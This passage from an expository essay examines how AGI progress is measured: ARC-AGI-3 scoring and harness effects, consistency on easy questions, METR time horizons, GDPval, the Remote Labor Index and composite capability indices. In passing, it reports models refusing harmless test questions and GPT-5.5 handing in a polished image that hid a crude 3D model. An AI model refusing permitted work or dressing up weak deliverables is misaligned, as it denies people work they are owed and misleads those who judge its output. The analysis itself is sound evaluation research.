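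A system evidently doesn't need broad abilities to do moderately well on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that got 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, more than ten times o3's score. The model is tiny by the standards of language models and presumably can do little besides these puzzles.

Critics had made similar points about the original version. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the computer scientist Ben Recht calls ARC "so specific and weird." José Hernández-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence, suggests that it may only test whether a model can recognise images, since earlier language models did well on similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words.

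### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with games. *Schema* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions about what the actions do or how to win. The player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan a route to it. Later levels recombine what the player discovered in earlier ones.

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, which stands in for experience in Chollet's formula. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, evaluators score each completed level by dividing a human baseline by the player's action count, squaring the result and capping it at 115%. The baseline is roughly the median action count among the people who tested the games. If it is 20 actions, a player who takes 20 scores 100% on that level, and one who takes 40 scores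 (20/40)², or 25%. A player who tries actions at random until something works therefore earns little credit.

Later levels also count for more. In a simplified game with three levels weighted 1, 2 and 3, an agent might match the human baseline on the first level, take twice as many actions as the baseline on the second and never finish the third. It would score (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 0%) ÷ 6, or 25%, despite completing two thirds of the levels. A low score can therefore result from using more actions than the baseline as well as from failing to finish levels.

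Frontier models scored under 1% at launch, and the table shows later scores. The standard column gives scores from the software ARC Prize uses to compare models. The other column gives scores from runs with an adapter that uses features the model's developer provides.

| Model | Released | Standard | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | No official score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
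| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% (setup not stated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

### The harness problem

The same model's score can thus differ by 30 points or more depending on its harness. OpenAI had investigated the reason in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse at the games than expected from its results elsewhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record when it grew past 175,000 characters.

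OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of the earlier conversation. With no change to the model's parameters, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports that the next model's best run in the standard harness scored 62.7% and cost about $26,000. Its best run with the adapter scored 99.9% and cost about $19,000. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights another of these results, in which Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's better record of past moves may explain much of the gain.

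Burnell and colleagues' rule of equal conditions favours the adapter. The people who tested the games could remember what they had just been thinking, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning after each move gives the model a handicap that no person had. OpenAI also points out that its products normally keep the reasoning. But ARC Prize chose a plain harness to make comparisons fairer and to expose weaknesses that a developer's software might hide. The plain harness also still separates the leading models, whose scores with the adapter are nearly the same.

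The choice of harness even changes the ranking on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and trails it by 2 with the other. A claim that one of them is better at the benchmark therefore needs to specify the harness.

Whether to test the model or the whole system depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what GPT-6.2 Astra can do in use should test it with its normal memory features. Measuring progress from one model to the next requires keeping the harness the same. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. With the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large improvement in under two months.

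A harness that supplies memory for any task also differs from one that engineers design for these games. According to TNW, Nvidia built a harness that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If such software contains strategies for exploring grid games, part of the score is due to the engineers who wrote them. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry in which the agent keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 with an open model on a single graphics card. Frieder credits the combination of many design, inference and training choices, so the score doesn't measure the model alone. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts different settings for different companies' models as long as "the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

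Conditions can differ even with a shared harness. People see the games as coloured pictures, while in OpenAI's runs the model received each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, part of the early gap between people and models came from the input format, much as Hernández-Orallo suspected of the original puzzles.

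In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test. ARC Prize did not claim that its results showed AGI. OpenAI had just announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only formalised and verified it. An evaluator has to credit each result to the system that produced it, so the discovery can't count toward Astra's profile.

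### Contamination and practice

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for its own evaluations, and 55 private ones for the contest. The private games are the best protected because contest entries run without an internet connection. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize normally has to send the semi-private games to the company's servers.

In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard. The model may have been trained on material about the public games, or those games may be easier. An evaluator can distinguish these explanations by giving both sets to people who have seen neither. If people also do better on the public games, difficulty is the more likely explanation.

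Developers sometimes have access to benchmark questions that are withheld from the public. Science News reports that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the dataset while it was developing o3. The model then answered more than a quarter of the problems correctly. OpenAI's access weakens this result as evidence that o3 can solve unseen problems, though it doesn't prove that o3 was trained on the benchmark.

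Secrecy also can't stop a company from practising on similar puzzles. The Decoder writes that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's logic. A model could then do well on secret puzzles because it had practised on thousands like them, and Chollet wanted to exclude skill gained that way. Changing the test's format is a partial check. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, or 38.3% with the better harness, so its skill at static puzzles had not carried over well to games. By November the best models did well on both tests. Faisal reports that ARC Prize hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4, on inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

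### Which people to compare with

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, but this does not mean that an ordinary person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the scoring rule makes one plausible. A tester who is twice as fast as the median baseline on one level and twice as slow on another of equal weight gets 115% for the first, because scores are capped there, and 25% for the second, for an average of 70%. Testers who give up also lose the later levels, which count most.

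"Human level" on this test could therefore mean 100% or about 48%. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup falls between the two, but the comparison is rough because the human estimate comes from a different set of games. With the adapter, Astra scored 99.9%, which meets or nearly meets either standard. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

Percentiles depend just as much on the choice of sample. Suppose a system scores 70 on a reasoning test. In a representative sample of adults with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 15, it would be at about the 75th percentile. Among university graduates with an average of 72 and a standard deviation of 12, it would be at about the 43rd. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the system is above the human median, even though each reported their own sample correctly. A claim of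 human-level ability is incomplete without a description of the people tested, how they were recruited, and whether they had a reason to try hard.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Most benchmarks count how many questions a system gets right, usually in one attempt at each. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures whether models get easy questions right every time. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam.

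The researchers wrote questions that at least one of five leading models got wrong in four tries, then wrote variants of each with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Four people answered each original question without tools, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than three answered correctly. After a further audit for ambiguity, 136 families of four questions remained, 544 in all.

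Each model answered every question six times. The strict measure is the chance that four tries at each of the four questions in a family are all correct, which takes 16 correct answers. Suppose a model misses one question once and gets the other three right every time. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%. But there are 15 ways to pick four tries out of six, and only 5 of them avoid the miss, so its strict score is 5/15, or 33%.

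The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on the strict measure, with 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. About 4 points of the larger gap came from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues counted as failures because the questions were harmless.

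A model can get a low strict score because its answers vary between tries or because it always gets certain questions wrong. If Astra's errors had fallen at random, its 97.8% accuracy would have given it only about a 70% chance of answering a question correctly 16 times in a row. Its actual rate was much higher because nearly all its errors were on the same few questions, about 2% of the total, which it missed every time. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions they always missed and half from answers that varied between tries.

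These results do not show that the best models are less reliable than people. People answered 90.8% of the final set of original questions correctly, a lower score than the leading models', even after questions that people found hard were removed. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same questions repeatedly. If people's mistakes were random, a person with 90.8% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure might be much higher, but without it there is no human baseline for the 86%.

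The pattern of errors shows more clearly how models differ from people. Before hard questions were removed, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and best on vision questions (84%). The models showed the opposite order on the final set, scoring 98% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 83% on vision. Because the two sets differ, only the order is comparable. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and most of these errors were misjudged positions or miscounted objects.

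More reasoning helped little with vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision. They gave the models no tools, so it is unclear whether tools for enlarging or marking up the images would prevent some of the errors.

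## Measuring performance on real work

A system could do well on puzzles and tests of separate faculties and still be unable to do anyone's job. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson, one of the first AI researchers, proposed a similar standard in 2005, in a paper that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes. To pass his "employment test", programs would have to "perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction they could do would measure progress toward human-level AI. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview of definitions, ranks the test as more demanding than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a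 degree.

Both definitions depend on what people happen to do for a living. Taken literally, they would not have counted the combustion engine as AGI even when most work was farm work, although one could object that it outperformed people at pulling ploughs and driving threshing machines. The engine took over the heaviest part of the farmer's job, but a tractor isn't highly autonomous, because a farmer still has to decide which field to plough and drive it there.

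The objection does expose a gap in economic definitions, though. Imagine a country where 70 out of every 100 workers farm and the rest are spread over 49 other occupations. A company builds autonomous robots that run farms better than people do. The robots outperform people at most of the country's work, yet they can do only one occupation in 50. Once the farmers find other jobs, the robots can do hardly any of the work people do for a living. An economic definition can avoid both problems by fixing the list of jobs at a stated date and reporting the share of occupations a system can do, along with the share of workers in those occupations.

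### Time horizons

Whole jobs are hard to test, so researchers usually test tasks taken from them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the time horizon.

The first step was to time professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted most of the 170 tasks. The tasks ranged from picking out a file by its name, which takes a few seconds, to projects of many hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes.

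The system then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve means finding the h and β that best match the results. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ gives a probability of 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

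Suppose a system succeeds on 86% of 15-minute tasks, 64% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. A curve with β = 0.86 (using natural logarithms) fits these results and crosses 50% at two hours, so h is two hours. The curve reaches 80% when the expression inside σ equals about 1.39, which requires a task a fifth as long as h. The 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes.

Real systems show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For an employer who can't easily check the work, even an 80% success rate may be too low. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short,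 and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can work unattended, as people often assume. When a system can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

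The scale is based on the times of people who are skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. When Kwa and colleagues took real jobs from METR's own software, contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. A company that reads "two hours" as two hours of its own experienced staff's time could overestimate the system considerably.

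### When the long tasks run out

Between 2019 and early 2025, the 50% horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for o3. The horizon then grew faster. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its horizon was measured at about 12 hours.

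The 95% confidence interval for those 12 hours runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, researchers need tasks that it fails, and METR had few left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Cotra points out that the human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses.

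When a set has few long tasks, a single result can change the estimated horizon by a factor of more than three. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, there are only four of them, and a system solves three. If the curve is as steep as in the earlier example, it crosses 50% at about 57 hours, far beyond any task in the set. If the system had solved only two, the curve would cross 50% at 16 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

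The trend seems more robust than any single model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the human times enter the calculation, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours would become about 5 or about 28 hours.

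Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether every doubling of an AI system's time horizon represents the same amount of progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 systems, he estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

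METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new evaluations in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at tasks that call for judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on coding problems by having software check millions of its answers, but they have no comparable check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

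Horizons measured inside companies are much shorter than METR's trend would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own work, and found the extrapolated ones 33 and 41 times as long. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own employees take, a good part of the gap could arise because people who already know the code work faster. Some of it may also come from the extrapolation, which infers horizons from a composite index of benchmark scores. Even so, the gap is large enough to matter when predicting what a model will do in an office.

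### Judging finished work

Software can check whether a program runs, but it can't reliably evaluate the quality of a legal memo or a floor plan. Two benchmarks therefore rely on people to judge the finished product.

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure AI performance on economically valuable work directly. It covers 44 occupations, the mainly digital ones with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and the work an expert produced. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

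Other experts in the same occupation then compare the AI's deliverable with the human one, both unlabelled, for a subset of 220 tasks. The score is the share of comparisons in which the AI's version wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original tests, at 47.6%. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy.

Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% is close to parity with the experts but probably somewhat below it, because ties count towards the score. If one comparison in five ended in a tie, a second expert exactly as good as the first would win 40% of comparisons and tie 20%, for a score of 60%. The score doesn't measure the share of the work in these occupations that Opus 4.1 could do. Two expert graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and graders may sometimes have recognised an AI by its style or, in Grok's case, because it occasionally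 referred to itself by name.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 whole freelance projects, most of them past work bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its deliverable with the professional's. The deliverable passes if it is at least as good as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

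The best system scored 2.5% in the original tests. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

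The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects a better harness as well as better models. In the newer models' harness, a second AI agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. As with ARC-AGI-3, the score measures the model and its harness together.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that its pass rate for older models matched the human one, then applied it to newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right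 program, and AI agents are still poor at operating such software. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help track relative progress, but its pass rates were badly inflated.

### Why 47.6% and 2.5% can both be right

In 2025, the best AI systems came close to matching experts on GDPval but failed nearly every project in the Remote Labor Index. Task length doesn't seem to explain the gap. Remote Labor Index projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success does not fall as projects get longer and, if anything, rises slightly. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which a professional does quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. This also means that a time horizon can't be used for this kind of work, because the method assumes that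 longer tasks are harder.

The kind of work is a more likely explanation. GDPval includes many documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models can produce largely by writing text and code. The freelance projects more often involve design, audio and video, where a worker has to use professional software and judge how the result looks or sounds. Mazeika and colleagues also left out some work that models may do well, such as back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily inspect it on a web-based platform.

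The pass standard adds to the difference. A GDPval expert picks the better of two deliverables, while a Remote Labor Index evaluator must also judge whether a client would accept the AI's version. One serious fault can make an otherwise good project fail. A system that met nine of ten requirements on every project would score 90% with partial credit, but its automation rate would be zero if clients insisted on all ten.

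Epoch AI has found a gap of this kind on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the marks on average. The next month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested their successors and four other models, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Only the second result is about replacing an employee, but the first is also useful, because a model that earns 65% of the marks might still save an employee time by producing a first draft.

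Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index tests work that depends on dealing with other people. GDPval's requests also include all the necessary context, whereas employees often have to find out what their boss wants. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of that context. A system could get full marks on both benchmarks and still fall short of "most economically valuable work", much of which is physical or involves colleagues, patients or customers.

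### What the whole economy can show

Economic statistics could be an alternative to tests, but GDP is a poor guide because building a data centre adds to it even if the models that run there turn out to be useless. Output per worker is a better measure, since systems that could do most work better than people should eventually raise it a great deal. Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact so far seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people.

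But productivity depends on both what a system can do and how many people use it. Suppose a model could halve the time needed for 40% of a country's work, and firms responsible for 10% of that work use it. The country saves 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 2% of its working time. If adoption rises to 30%, the saving triples to 6% with the same model. Potts (2026), in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, writes that research on workplace adoption by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis does not match the industry's "puffery". Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because firms had to change their procedures and governments had to change their rules. They therefore treat adoption and GDP as lagging indicators.

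Measures based on cost can also fail to show what a system can do. The Remote Labor Index includes a measure called autoflation, the percentage by which the total cost of the projects falls if a client always uses the cheapest method that works. Suppose three projects cost $200, $600 and $1,200 when people do them, and a system can complete only the first, for $50. The total falls from $2,000 to $1,850, so autoflation is 7.5%. If the system charged $250, the client would hire the freelancer and autoflation would be zero, although the automation rate would still be one in three.

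The number of workers a technology has replaced can greatly understate what it can do, and robots are an extreme case. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

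Regulation can also keep a capable system out of use. Export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5, and while the model was unavailable, nobody could use it to draw floor plans, even though its ability to draw them had not changed.

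## Combining many scores into one number

Testing a model on cognitive faculties, puzzles and paid work produces dozens of scores, but people who ask about progress usually want one. A composite index reduces the scores to a single number, and the rule for combining them can affect the result as much as the scores do.

If a system scores 90% in nine abilities and 1% in a tenth, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) is 81%. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together) is 57%. The harmonic mean (10 divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals) is 9%.

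The rule also determines which improvements raise the combined score. The table shows the effect of adding 10 points to the system's weakest ability or to one of its strongest.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 90%, one at 1% | 81% | 57% | 9% |
| The weak ability rises to 11% | 82% | 73% | 52% |
| A strong ability rises to 100% | 82% | 58% | 9% |

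The right rule depends on how the abilities work together. If each score is the chance of success at a task that needs only that ability, the system will on average succeed at 81% of such tasks, and the arithmetic mean is a fair summary. But if a task needs all ten abilities in turn, the chances multiply and the system succeeds about 0.4% of the time, so even the harmonic mean is far too high.

### A penalty for uneven abilities

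The ten-ability AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so excellent mathematics can make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. His alternative uses a formula that covers all three means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

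Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati averages the results over the range of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (the figure in the early version of the AGI Score paper) to 24%.

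GPT-5's 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of a full score. A floor of 1%, which few tests could distinguish from zero, would have raised GPT-5's result to about 36%.

Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, three points higher than GPT-5's, but by his formula its coherence score would more than double, to about 55%. A reader who saw only the coherence score might think the successor had improved at nearly everything.

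Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that they are close to scores on hard benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a difficult set of reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests need not mean the same thing. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 does not imply that its abilities are 95.8% coherent.

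The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of its scores on five narrower skills, including a zero for adapting. Combining those five scores with a geometric mean instead gives 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. Finer divisions tend to expose more zeros, and each zero lowers the total.

The coherence score is a useful warning that a good average may hide a serious weakness. But for someone who defines AGI as matching an adult in all ten abilities, the number of abilities that meet the standard is easier to interpret than any mean.

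### Comparing models that took different tests

An average compares systems fairly only if they all take the same tests, which rarely happens over several years. Benchmarks become saturated, so researchers stop running them and write harder ones, on which the older models would have scored zero. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but it has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

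They filled the gaps with a method similar to item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Their paper, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that every score follows one formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. σ is the logistic function from the time-horizon formula, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

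Scores from models tested on both an easy and a hard benchmark put the two benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose model A scores 73% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y, while model B scores 73% on Y and has never been tested on X. Assume that both slopes are 1, and set X's difficulty at 0. Since σ(1) is 73% and σ(−1) is 27%, A's capability must be 1 and Y's difficulty 2, which puts B's capability at 3. The formula predicts that B would score σ(3), or 95%, on X.

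Real scores never fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues used software to adjust all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, bringing the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. GPT-4's estimated capability was 1.60, and GPT-5's, at its high reasoning setting, was 2.65.

The same rise in capability can look small or large, depending on the benchmark. The table shows the formula's predictions for these two models on three hypothetical benchmarks, each with a slope of 2.

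| Difficulty | Score at capability 1.60 | Score at capability 2.65 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 99.5% | 3 |
| 2.1 | 26.9% | 75.0% | 48 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 1 |

The easiest benchmark is saturated, and the hardest is still too difficult for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. An evaluator who used only one of these two benchmarks would conclude that little had changed between the models.

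How soon a benchmark saturates depends on its slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI, on the published version of the index, which uses larger numbers. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability well, but only within a narrow range. Near 50%, one percentage point on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 0.2 index points. Between 98% and 99%, it corresponds to more than 3, so a few mislabelled questions could change the estimate considerably.

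The method does not correct faults in the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably has too much mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Some benchmarks are also bad. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed several in October 2026, it verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to grade four more.

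### A scale with no zero

The ratio between two models' capability scores doesn't measure their relative capability, because it depends on where the scale's zero is set. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a ratio of about 60%. If they had chosen a benchmark 1.5 units harder, the two models would be at 0.10 and 1.15, and the ratio would be 9%. The predicted benchmark scores would be the same, because the formula uses only the difference between C and D.

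The unit is just as arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for convenience, and that the index has no maximum. Without a starting point and an endpoint, the index can't give a percentage of the way to AGI, but it can rank systems and express one gap as a multiple of another.

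Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models' combined scores rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly half the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

This comparison assumes that a unit means the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that in theory it does, so a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) disagrees in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. He thinks the intervals come from the modelling assumptions.

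Replacing each capability C with e^C and each difficulty D with e^D, and rewriting the curve to match, leaves every predicted score unchanged but turns a steady gain of 0.55 units a year into growth of 73% a year. Benchmark scores alone therefore can't show whether AI capability grows linearly or exponentially.

A sudden change of pace is more informative, because it appears on both versions of the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But when they tested their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A later Epoch AI analysis provides better support. It found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, though the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

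To make the capability scores more concrete, Ho and colleagues related them to METR's 50% time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known horizons and tested it on the rest. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the horizons on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.85), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. For GPT-5, the line gives a horizon of about three hours, compared with the 2 hours 17 minutes METR measured.

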